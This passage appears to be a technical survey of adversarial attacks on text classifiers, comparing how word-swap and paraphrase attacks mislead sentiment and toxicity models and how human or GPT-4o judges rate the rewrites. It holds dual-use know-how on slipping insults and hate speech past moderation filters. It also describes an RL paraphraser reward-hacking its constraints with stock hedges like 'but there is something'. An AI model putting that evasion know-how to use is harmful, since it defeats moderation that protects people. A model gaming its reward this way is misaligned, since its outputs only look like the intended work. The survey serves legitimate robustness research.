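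Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 rewrites, from twelve attacks, on a five-point scale. They counted a rewrite as keeping its label if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. By this measure, 52.4% of the IMDB rewrites and 50.7% of the SST-2 rewrites kept their labels, compared with about 81% for each of the three abuse datasets.

Insults may remain clearer to readers after an attack because one comment often contains several. TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon" in a Wikipedia comment that calls its readers fools with small brains. The classifier then labeled the comment "non-toxic", but readers would still see that it is insulting.

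The sentiment figures are probably too low, though. When Pruthi and colleagues checked their own misspelling attack, 48 of 50 reviews had kept their sentiment. In the benchmark's ratings, only 61% of the attack's SST-2 rewrites and 50% of its IMDB rewrites did. Typing errors can't have reversed that many opinions. The benchmark counted a median rating of exactly 3 as a lost label, and many SST sentences were close to neutral before they were altered. The workers rated only altered texts, so we can't tell how many of the originals would have failed the same test. The gaps between attacks are more informative. On SST-2, 31% of BAE's rewrites kept their label, compared with 43% of TextFooler's and 58% of DeepWordBug's, which use misspellings.

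### Why the studies disagree

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher figures than Asthana and colleagues found for the same attacks on the same benchmark. The table shows the share of rewrites that kept their label in four studies.

| Study | Texts | TextFooler | BAE, replacing only |
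|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan (BAE's inventors) | Three datasets | 79–83% | 84–85% |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 93% | 82% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 41% | 45% |
| Asthana and colleagues | SST-2 | 43% | 31% |

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers treated undecided readers. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which makes attacks look better. Asthana and colleagues counted neutral verdicts against the attack, which makes attacks look worse.

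Length also affects whether readers see the original meaning. One IMDB reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The new sentence is praise on its own, but Mozes and colleagues' readers saw the whole review and gave it the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was still hostile. A 20-word snippet doesn't give readers that much context.

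TextBugger mostly misspells words, which partly explains the roughly 95% that Li and colleagues reported for it. But the choice of attack can't explain why BAE scored about 85% with its inventors' three annotators and 55% with Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers. The selection of texts probably contributed to that gap, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts. However, they found no correlation between the perturbation rate and the share of correct labels.

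In many studies, researchers also ask people whether the meaning has survived, and the results depend on how they put the question. Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form on which workers rate how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to rate sentences that share most of their words as similar, even when the meanings differ. So they asked ten workers per pair whether they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree". The average score was 3.28 for TextFooler's rewrites and 2.70 for those produced by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack.

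Workers can misread even a clear question. In a trial run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), surprisingly many workers agreed that replacing a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", preserves the meaning of a sentence. They were apparently judging whether both words fit the sentence. The researchers added a note explaining the task and rejected workers who failed test pairs of this kind.

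Hauser and colleagues also blame the way researchers present the texts. Workers who get two long documents that differ in a few words may report that the documents match without looking for the differences. Highlighting the changed words makes them harder to overlook.

A rewrite can keep the original's label but change its meaning, as when a complaint about the script becomes a complaint about the acting. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers gave IGA's rewrites the correct label 87.5% of the time, but gave them only 2.58 out of 4 for preserving the meaning.

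### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues applied the stricter standard to individual words. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed each swap inside an 11-word window, and asked five workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

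Most attacks change several words. If q is the probability that a single swap is acceptable and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, the share of rewrites in which every swap is acceptable is

P(valid) = Σ_i p(i) q^i

With q = 0.24, a rewrite with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three just over 1%. Hauser and colleagues average these chances over the number of swaps each attack made, and estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful rewrites and 1% of BAE's are valid. Their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

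The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, but they aren't. Hauser and colleagues think it therefore overestimates the share of valid rewrites, because readers who accept two changes separately might not accept them together. But it could also greatly underestimate that share. Some texts are full of words with safe synonyms, so good swaps may be concentrated in those texts. In the extreme case, 24% of the rewrites would contain only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, so 24% would be valid no matter how many words the attack changed. The 96% to 99% also can't be compared with Dyrmishi and colleagues' 28% of wrong labels, because a swap can change the meaning without changing the label.

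Morris and colleagues tested the stricter standard by building it into the attack. They asked workers about swaps and rewrites at various similarity scores to find the score at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The resulting minimum cosine was 0.9 between word vectors, up from 0.5 in TextFooler's code, and 0.98 between sentence vectors. They added a grammar checker and attacked BERT again.

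| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning rating (1–5), original → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |

The word filter reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence filter and 15.0% without the grammar checker. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' results, in which attacks that limit the distance between word vectors preserved more of the original labels.

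The strict filters also reject good swaps. Hauser and colleagues point out that workers accepted some swaps with scores well below these thresholds, so a careful attacker could achieve more than 13.9%. Some of the errors that remain after filtering are convincing. For example, BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive.

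### A defence that makes its own swaps

Hauser and colleagues suspected that many attacks work by using words that BERT rarely encountered in training. On Yelp, the median word TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the training data, and the median replacement occurred 19 times. Their defence therefore exposes the classifier to random synonyms, without running any attack.

During training, the program uses gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text. It replaces each with a random neighbour among the counter-fitted vectors and adds the altered text to the training data under its original label. Neighbours with a lower cosine are more likely to be chosen because attacks also tend to use them. When the trained classifier receives a text, the program makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, adds up the classifier's raw scores for each class,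 and chooses the class with the highest total.

On Yelp, the extra training cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 29.8%, and the eight copies cut it to 4.4%. Accuracy on clean text fell by less than a point. The training took about nine hours. Adversarial training with freshly generated attacks took 108 hours and still left a success rate of 59.5%, though the researchers stopped it early.

The 4.4% figure is less certain than the 29.8% because Hauser and colleagues attacked the retrained classifier without the copies, then checked how many of the finished rewrites the copies corrected. A real attacker would query the whole system. The researchers expect this would still be difficult, because random replacements make it harder to see which words matter, but did not test this.

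They also changed TextFooler to compare each rewrite with the original instead of the previous version. That change alone lowered its success rate against undefended BERT from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Tighter limits on both words and sentences lowered it to 11.1%. BERT still fails on about one review in nine under those limits, so calling it robust is generous, but that is closer to the truth than a 90% success rate suggests.

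### Discounting a success rate

A success rate can be corrected for rewrites that changed the true label:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful rewrites that keep their label

TextFooler succeeded on 85% of IMDB reviews, and readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave about 72% of rewrites the correct label. Multiplying the two would mean that for about 61% of reviews, the attack succeeds and readers still give the correct label. This is only an illustration, because the 72% comes from a different study, which used a different classifier and averaged over nine attacks on short reviews. Replacing the 72% with TextFooler's own 85.9% would give 73%.

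The formula also blames the attack for readers' ordinary mistakes. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts. Suppose they misread rewrites equally often, and let v be the share of rewrites that really kept their label. Then

0.8878v + 0.1122(1 − v) = 0.7186

which gives v ≈ 0.78, and the illustrative success rate rises from 61% to about 66%.

Taking both figures from the same texts is better, and Mozes and colleagues' data allow it. The researchers ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews and had 43 crowd workers rewrite the same reviews by hand. The workers could replace only single words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Their screen coloured the words that mattered most to the classifier, a version of RoBERTa, and showed the classifier's new prediction after every round of changes. Other people then rated the results.

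| Source of the swaps | Changed the classifier's label | Of these, kept the sentiment | Valid success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |

The discount hardly affects TextFooler here, partly because the reviews were long and partly because Mozes and colleagues excluded neutral ratings. The crowd workers did worst, even though they could understand the reviews. Perhaps they found it easiest to shift the prediction by softening the criticism. They used only 10.9 queries on average, but that count excludes the queries needed to colour the words.

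### What an attacker can put up with

A low rate of valid rewrites is a bigger problem for testers than for attackers. A tester measuring how often a classifier fails has to discount the invalid rewrites, but someone trying to get an insult past a filter can read each rewrite and discard the bad ones before posting. If only 55% are usable, as with BAE, the attacker has to read about two rewrites to find one that works. The 13.9% that Morris and colleagues' strict filters left on IMDB could also be enough for a spammer with thousands of messages.

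The text also doesn't always have to be fluent. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download pirated PDFs. They know somebody has altered the file to get it past a filter, and they don't care as long as they can read it. The target of an insult will likewise understand it in clumsy English.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers judged 60% of the rewrites to be computer-altered. That would matter a great deal for a fake review or a phishing email, where the reader has to believe the text is genuine. But the figure may overstate the risk of discovery, because the questionnaire told readers about computer-altered text and asked them to look for it, and they also suspected 21% of the unaltered texts.

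### Language models as judges

Some recent studies use language models to judge the rewrites, which is much cheaper than paying hundreds of readers. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack that never queries its target, and assesses it with both ChatGPT and four human evaluators. The humans judged whether each text was toxic, how well it preserved the original meaning and how natural it sounded. The paper reports good results, but an evaluation with four people, run by the attack's own inventors, is much like the small studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues set out to improve on.

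*LBA* (2026), which introduces a hard-label attack for small query budgets, uses GPT-4o to check whether attacks succeed by changing a text's meaning. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR snippets correctly. For rewrites that five attacks had made against BERT, the paper reports a measure called CR, which ranged from 60.6% to 66.2%, with LBA's own attack highest. If CR is the share of rewrites that GPT-4o still labels correctly, the model mislabelled more than a third of each attack's rewrites.

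But GPT-4o is also a classifier, and a swap that misleads BERT may mislead GPT-4o too. GPT-4o would then label the meaning as changed where a human reader sees no change, and a valid adversarial example would count as a failure. Running GPT-4o on texts that people have already labelled, such as Dyrmishi and colleagues' published data, would show how often this happens.

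## Models trained to paraphrase reviews past a classifier

A word-swapping attack leaves most of a sentence in place, so it can't, for example, turn a passive sentence into an active one. An attack that rewrites the whole sentence can, but then comparing the old and new words one by one no longer shows whether the meaning has changed. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, give the example of a headline, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership", which their program changed to "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership". The two headlines mean nearly the same thing, but a word-by-word comparison pairs "Turkey" with "EU", "is" with "puts", "put" with "Turkey" and "EU" with "full", none of which are synonyms.

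Their program, RewritingSampler, hides a random word and replaces it with one that has a high probability under BERT and keeps the sentence close to the original. It then repeats this with other words. To measure closeness, it adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence, leaving out very common ones, and takes the cosine between the two sums. A rewrite counted as a success only if this cosine was at least 0.95 and its perplexity was at most double the original's. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and clumsy writing tends to score high. Within these limits, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86% to 60.7%, about the same as TextFooler's 60.1%. With looser limits (a cosine of at least 0.90 and up to five times the original perplexity), it fell to 26.9%, compared with 38.7% for TextFooler.

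A sum of word vectors ignores word order. One review complained that a film's ideas "just won't fly with most intelligent viewers". The rewrite began "this rather intelligent movie", and the classifier's label changed to positive. Moving "intelligent" from the viewers to the film does not change the sum, but it turns a complaint into something like praise. The rewriter's training probably made this worse. For each class, the researchers tuned a copy of BERT only on texts from the other classes, so the copy that rewrote negative reviews was trained on positive ones. They did not ask readers whether the original labels still fit the rewritten texts.

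### Rewarding a paraphraser for misleading a classifier

RewritingSampler starts a new search for every text, but researchers can instead train a model once to produce misleading paraphrases. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its weights to make outputs that earn a high numerical reward more likely. They rewarded the model for misleading the classifier, keeping the meaning and changing few letters. Its rewrites cut a neural network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.95% to 18.5%, and crowd workers' labels for the rewrites matched the original labels 94.6% of the time. But the researchers had also trained the model to misspell words, so these results don't show how well paraphrasing works by itself.

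Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with a version of Google's T5 that only paraphrased. They trained it against sentiment classifiers for MR and Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences that annotators labelled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. All texts had at most 32 tokens.

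Let V be the classifier's loss of confidence in the correct label y when paraphrase x′ replaces the original x:

V(x, x′) = f(x)_y − f(x′)_y

The reward is then

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ(x, x′) · V(x, x′)))

where δ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. A loss of 0.1 earns a reward of 3.5, and any loss above about 0.29 earns the maximum of 10. A paraphrase that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.65 therefore gets full marks even though the label hasn't changed.

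There are five constraints:

- A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, must put the probability of a contradiction below 0.2.
- The cosine between the two sentence vectors must be at least 0.8.
- A model trained on judgements of grammar must give the paraphrase a probability of at least 0.5 of being acceptable English.
- The lengths must be within 30 characters of each other.
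- The paraphrase must not start or end with a linking phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original does.

Some reviews are much easier to attack than others, so the same reward can be a poor result for one and a good result for another. Roth and colleagues correct for this with a separate baseline b(x) for each review, the average reward of the 48 paraphrases that the model most recently produced for it in a periodic check. The training signal is

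R(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − b(x) − 0.4 · D

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original paraphraser. This last term discourages the model from forgetting how to write English. Suppose a paraphrase earns 6 and D is close to zero. For an easy review with a baseline of 8, R is −2 and training makes that paraphrase less likely. For a hard review with a baseline of 1, R is 5 and training makes it more likely.

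### "But there is something"

Roth and colleagues originally planned only the first three constraints and added the other two after seeing what the model did without them. One MR snippet reads "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". During training, the model cut this off after "well-intentioned", padded it with "and and and", appended a phone number, translated part of it into French and changed "fails to hit" to "fails to fail to hit". Some of these outputs broke the constraints and received no reward, but others exploited gaps in them.

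The model could exploit one of the gaps by softening a sentence, putting "although" before it and "nonetheless" after it without changing anything in between. This met the first three constraints because it hardly affected the similarity score, contradicted nothing and was passable English. The added words also suggested a favourable second half that never came, which was evidently enough to lower the classifier's confidence. The researchers banned these words because they worked on review after review without the model having to produce a real paraphrase.

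The model kept softening reviews despite the ban. In another snippet, a reviewer writes that a film "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". Roth and colleagues print eight of the trained model's candidate paraphrases of it, from the setting with the highest success rate. Seven end with "but there is something" and the eighth with "but there is some". With a different setting, the model wrote that unlikable characters "may even have" a self-conscious hipness. A list of forbidden phrases can't cover every way to hedge, and the model had thousands of attempts to find one that wasn't listed.

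Most readers would probably still call the snippet with "but there is something" negative, so it would be a valid adversarial example if the classifier calls it positive. But the model reuses the same trick, and the researchers had hoped for paraphrases tailored to each review.

### Success rates, and what the annotators thought

Roth and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of 48 paraphrases changed the label and met the constraints. They applied the same constraints to several word-swapping attacks.

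| Attack | MR, success | MR, queries | Financial news, success | Financial news, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| IGA | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

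(The running text of the paper gives the best rates as 61.9% and 82.0%, without explaining the difference from its tables.)

The first row makes the training look slightly more effective than it was. Both paraphraser rows use beam search, which collects the most probable wordings, and before training these were nearly identical. With methods that generate more varied text, the untrained paraphraser reached 30.6% on MR and 21.4% on financial news. Results also varied a lot between training runs, and the table shows the best of three, chosen on separate validation data.

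The 48 queries don't include those made during training. Every update of the baselines takes 48 queries for each of the 2,972 MR training snippets, or about 143,000 in total. Like the ready-made dictionaries of swaps, a trained paraphraser is only worthwhile for someone who plans to attack very many texts.

Three of the researchers checked the labels themselves, without knowing which method had produced each text. They checked rewrites of 41 financial news sentences but no movie reviews. They judged that 59% of the trained model's rewrites kept their label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser.

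The financial examples show how paraphrases lost the original label. One original, "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", counts as negative. The trained model changed it to "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs". That would be good news to an investor, so "positive" is arguably correct. Yet the paraphrase easily passes the contradiction test because it still says the company will cut ten jobs.

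The researchers ran this check on a version of the model that generates more varied text, which succeeded on about 80% of the financial sentences. Multiplying that by 59% gives a valid success rate of about 47%, compared with 13% for the untrained paraphraser. The true rate could be higher, since an attacker with many successful rewrites of a sentence needs only one that keeps its label. But extra rewrites don't help if they all rely on the same phrase about benefits.

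### Rewriting, then undoing what wasn't needed

R&R, short for "rewrite and rollback", makes changes in random places and afterwards takes back as many as it can. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, describe it as a way to improve fluency, similarity and misclassification together. (They added the rollback in a 2022 revision, which is also the source of the results below.)

In each rewriting step, the program hides three consecutive words and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. It then computes a score with three penalties:

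C(u) = 5 · min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 · min(cos(u, x) − 0.95, 0) + 2 · min(m(u), 0)

Here ppl is perplexity, cos is the cosine between the sentence vectors of the rewrite u and the original x, and m is the log probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the correct one. A rewrite gets the best possible score, 0, if the classifier mislabels it, its perplexity is no higher than the original's, and its cosine is at least 0.95. A cosine of 0.90 lowers the score by one point, as does a 20% rise in perplexity.

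The program always accepts a change that raises the score, C. It accepts a change that lowers the score with probability e^(C(new) − C(old)), which is 61% for a loss of half a point and 5% for a loss of three. This lets it keep a change that does nothing alone but works with a later one. TextFooler's greedy search would miss such combinations. After every ten steps, the program takes the rewrites that already mislead the classifier and restores the original words one by one, keeping each restoration only if the label stays wrong.

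The researchers attacked BERT and accepted only rewrites with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.95. The HATE dataset contains tweets labelled for hate speech. To measure label match, the researchers asked two crowd workers per text whether it belonged to its original class, and scored "agree" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0.

| Attack | MR, success | MR, label match | HATE, success | HATE, label match |
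|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 26.0% | 0.92 | 30.6% | 0.46 |
| CLARE | 48.4% | 0.74 | 31.0% | 0.81 |
| R&R | 63.4% | 0.85 | 55.3% | 0.76 |

Multiplying success by label match gives R&R roughly 54% on MR and 42% on HATE, well ahead of CLARE's 36% and 25%. TextFooler's label match on HATE is only 0.46, even though its rewrites passed the same strict similarity filter. One likely reason is that TextFooler starts with the most important word, which in a hateful tweet is often the insult. A milder replacement barely changes the sentence vector but may leave nothing hateful in the tweet.

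R&R's successful attacks often barely change the text. "Go back under your rock" became "go back under the rock", and the classifier's label changed from toxic to harmless. The strict filter and the rollback both favour small edits like this, and Xu and colleagues group R&R with the word-level attacks. Small edits make R&R's output easier to check than Roth and colleagues' paraphrases, but they lack the freedom that sentence rewriting was supposed to bring.

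### Does each sentence imply the other?

The contradiction test let through the company that would "benefit" from job cuts because it only asks whether two sentences conflict. A stricter test asks whether each follows from the other. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, build this into a method called Targeted Paraphrasing via RL, or TPRL. Their measure is mutual implication:

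MI(A, B) = [P(A implies B) + P(B implies A)] / 2

where a natural language inference model supplies both probabilities. The reward for a rewrite x′ gives equal weight to misleading the classifier and keeping the meaning:

r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y | x′)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x′)

with p(y | x′) being the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Because the two parts are added, a rewrite that completely misleads the classifier but has nothing to do with the original earns 0.5, the same as an exact copy that misleads nobody. In Roth and colleagues' reward, an unrelated rewrite earns nothing. Kassem and Saad make up for this by discarding rewrites with a mutual implication below 0.5 after training.

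Averaging the two directions can still pass a rewrite that changes the meaning. The sentence about benefiting from job cuts implies that the cuts happened, but the reverse isn't true. If the two probabilities were 1 and 0, the average would be exactly 0.5 and the rewrite would pass. Requiring each direction to reach a minimum separately would prevent this.

To improve the classifiers, Kassem and Saad added the surviving rewrites to the training data and retrained each one. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts before and after retraining. The offensive texts are tweets, and the hate speech comes from a white supremacist forum.

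| Classifier | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.88% → 91.15% | 84.76% → 85.11% | – |
| BERT, large | 91.43% → 92.58% | 85.11% → 85.58% | – |
| RoBERTa | 94.34% → 94.00% | 83.95% → 85.00% | 91.90% → 92.45% |
| RoBERTa, large | 93.73% → 94.72% | 85.93% → 84.53% | 92.45% → 92.05% |
| DeBERTa, large | 94.89% → 95.82% | 84.65% → 85.93% | 89.50% → 92.30% |

Kassem and Saad call the improvement consistent, but accuracy fell in three of these 13 cases and most of the gains are small. On SST-2, BERT classified only about five more of the 1,821 reviews correctly. The largest gain was DeBERTa's on hate speech, but TPRL's rewrites are probably not the main reason. DeBERTa scored exactly 89.50% without them and again after training on the output of two other paraphrasers, which suggests that all three versions labelled every post "not hate". TPRL's rewrites may have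 helped correct this, but a rival method's rewrites also raised accuracy, to 92.95%. When the researchers attacked the smaller BERT on the hate data, the generator's rewrites never misled it and training collapsed.

Accuracy on the adversarial rewrites rose by an average of about eight points across five classifiers, but each one still got more than half of the rewrites wrong.

In a human check on SST-2, annotators accepted 72% of TPRL's rewrites, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier sentence-level attacks. The 72% is 26 rewrites out of 36, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. According to the paper, annotators judged whether the sentiment matched, but the printed instructions were to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The instructions were also lenient, since annotators were to answer yes even if the match was only partial.

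### What an automatic judge can miss

When an attack swaps one word for another, a checker can look up the two words in a dictionary of antonyms or highlight them for human readers. A paraphrase has no such word pairs, so the checker has to compare two whole sentences.

Similarity scores can reject good paraphrases and accept ones that change the meaning. TPRL's rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.74 with their originals, so Roth and colleagues' minimum of 0.8 would probably have rejected many of them, including good ones. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) reports that many paraphrases of news had large shifts in sentiment but high scores on BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing BERT's word vectors for the two texts. Kassem and Saad point out that BERTScore also rates "I bought an iPad" as very similar to "I bought a Laptop".

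Testing whether a paraphrase keeps a review's meaning can't determine whether the label still applies, because the meaning can change while the sentiment stays the same. One of TPRL's original reviews praises *The Bourne Identity* for proving that "a fresh take is always possible". The paraphrase still praises the film, but for proving nearly the opposite, that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel".

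A toxic text can be made civil without losing its meaning, as in detoxification. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o mini rewrites toxic texts, with separate checks that the content is preserved and the toxicity is removed. An attack that checks only the content would count many of these rewrites as successes, even though they are no longer toxic.

### Language models that need no training

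Since 2025, researchers have often skipped the reinforcement learning and asked a large language model to paraphrase. *HateBench* (2025) includes such an attack on hate-speech detectors, using hate speech generated by language models, and reports that the paraphrasing model never refused. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models rewrote true and deceptive statements to reverse a lie detector's classification, and each prompt included the earlier attempts and the detector's responses. The task is different from labelling reviews, but the method would carry over directly. It requires a conversation about each text instead of the hours of training that Roth and colleagues needed. Unless someone adds a separate check, the model still has to judge whether its paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

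A site could use the same tool to defend itself, by paraphrasing every comment before classifying it. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tests this on hateful and toxic texts that cooperating language models had rewritten to mislead another language model. When given the prompt that earlier work recommended, GPT-4o kept replying with a sentence about its training data instead of paraphrasing, so the researchers had to write a new prompt. Paraphrasing may remove an odd phrase like "but there is something". It is less likely to help when the attack has softened the whole comment, because a faithful paraphrase of a mild comment is also mild.

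## Word swaps and attention heads in toxic-comment classifiers

A sentiment classifier usually picks one of two labels, but many toxicity classifiers can give a comment several, because the same sentence can be an insult, a threat and obscene. To get the comment past the filter, an attacker has to make the classifier drop every one of these labels. Toxic comments are also rare, and attackers usually want only to change the result from toxic to harmless. An attack or defence can therefore look effective when judged by overall accuracy because of what it does to harmless comments.

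### Every toxic label has to go

ToxicTrap is a score-based attack from Amazon that rewrites only toxic texts. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, gave it two goal functions, which are the tests that decide whether a rewrite counts as a success. One is for classifiers that put each text in exactly one class:

F(x) ≠ b and F(x′) = b

where b is the class "benign". With two classes, this is the usual definition of a successful attack, limited to toxic originals. With three classes, such as benign, offensive and hateful, it rules out a rewrite that only moves a text from "hateful" to "offensive".

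The other goal function is for multilabel classifiers, which score each label separately. The scores don't have to add up to 1, and a label applies if its score is above 0.5. A rewrite succeeds if

F_b(x) = 0, F_b(x′) = 1, and F_t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t

so "benign" must switch on and every toxic label must be off. To guide the search, ToxicTrap adds the benign score to (1 − score) for each toxic label and looks for rewrites with a higher total. The scores below are invented, and the table has three toxic labels where the real classifier has five.

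| Text | Benign | Obscene | Insult | Threat | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.36 | – |
| Rewrite A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3.28 | Failure |
| Rewrite B | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 2.78 | Success |

Rewrite A almost eliminates the insult score and looks very benign, but a site that hides obscene comments would still hide it. Rewrite B is less impressive on every label except "obscene", and it gets through. The total favours A, so it is only a rough guide. (In the pseudocode that Bespalov and colleagues print, the program checks a rewrite for success only if its total beats the best so far. If it tried A first, it would pass over B.)

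*Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification* (2021) had already defined attacks on multilabel text classifiers when Bespalov and colleagues published theirs, which they believed was the first. In the simplest version from 2021, the attacker only has to push one correct label out of the classifier's top few. The hard-label attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) instead aims for as little overlap as possible between the old and new sets of labels. Neither goal suits someone trying to evade a toxicity filter. Removing "insult" doesn't help if "obscene" remains, and changing "insult" to "threat" reduces the overlap to zero but probably gets the comment more attention from moderators.

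### ToxicTrap's success rates

ToxicTrap can misspell a word, replace a letter with a lookalike, or swap the word for one of its 20 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. It ranks the words by replacing each with the unknown token. The greedy search and the filters for part of speech and sentence similarity are much like TextFooler's.

The researchers attacked a version of BERT trained on tweets and two DistilBERT classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments. The paper attributes the comments to Wikipedia, but the 1.48 million training texts and the label names fit the Civil Comments data much better.

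| Classifier | Toxic texts caught before attack | Attack success rate | Success rate after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or benign | 59.8% | 99.3% | 60.3% |
| Comments, several labels | 65.5% | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Tweets, three classes | 96.6% | 72.2% | 11.2% |

An attack took about 48 queries on average. The extra labels barely slowed it, perhaps because one rude word often raises several scores at once, so hiding that word lowers them all.

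The first column matters as much as the second because the two-class comment classifier missed about 40% of the toxic comments before anyone altered them. ToxicTrap attacked only the toxic comments that the classifier had caught. Only about 5% of all comments were toxic, so the classifier could miss this many and still have high overall accuracy.

Synonym swaps alone succeeded on 96.8% of the two-class comments, so the attack didn't depend on misspellings. In the paper's opening example, the toxicity score of "The village idiot" drops from 92.83% to 0.066% when a cruder insult replaces "idiot", which is a clear failure by the classifier. But another rewrite changes "shitty arena tour" to "lousy arena tour" in a tweet about a band. If the tweet was offensive only because of the swear word, the classifier is right to label the new version "benign".

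TextFooler often rewrote hateful tweets so that they were no longer hateful, probably in the same way. Bespalov and colleagues measured ToxicTrap's success, its queries and the share of words it changed, but not how often its rewrites stopped being toxic. They noticed that replacements from a masked language model sometimes left nothing toxic, as when "child" replaced an insulting word, and recommended using counter-fitted vectors instead.

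### Retraining, then attacking again

The researchers also used ToxicTrap's rewrites for adversarial training, then attacked the retrained classifiers again. On the two-class comments, the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 60.3%, and ToxicTrap needed twice as many queries and had to change 13.0% of the words instead of 6.8%. The retrained classifier would still catch only about a quarter of toxic comments under attack, since it also misses many unaltered ones.

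On the tweets, the success rate fell much further, to 11.2%, with no loss of F1 on clean text. Adversarial training had been much less effective against TextFooler on film reviews. One possible reason is that 83% of the training tweets were offensive or hateful. A classifier that labels every unclear tweet as offensive will seldom be wrong on such data, but on ordinary comments it would flag many harmless ones, as TaeBench's DistilBERT did.

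Bespalov and colleagues also trained the tweet classifier on rewrites from five older attacks, including TextBugger and TextFooler, but not on rewrites from ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap then succeeded on only 6.1% of the tweets. They take this as a sign that training on several attacks protects against unseen ones, but ToxicTrap uses the same kinds of misspellings as TextBugger and the same word vectors as TextFooler, so the classifier had already trained on similar rewrites. This training also lowered F1 on clean tweets from 0.73 to 0.685.

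### An attacker who only has public data

ToxicTrap needs confidence scores, which most commenters never see. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) considers an attacker who can't query the classifier but can download public comments with toxicity labels.

The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 1.78 million such comments. The classifier gives every word a weight, and they built a lexicon from the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. "Idiot", "idiots" and "stupidity" topped the list, and "silly" ranked 67th.

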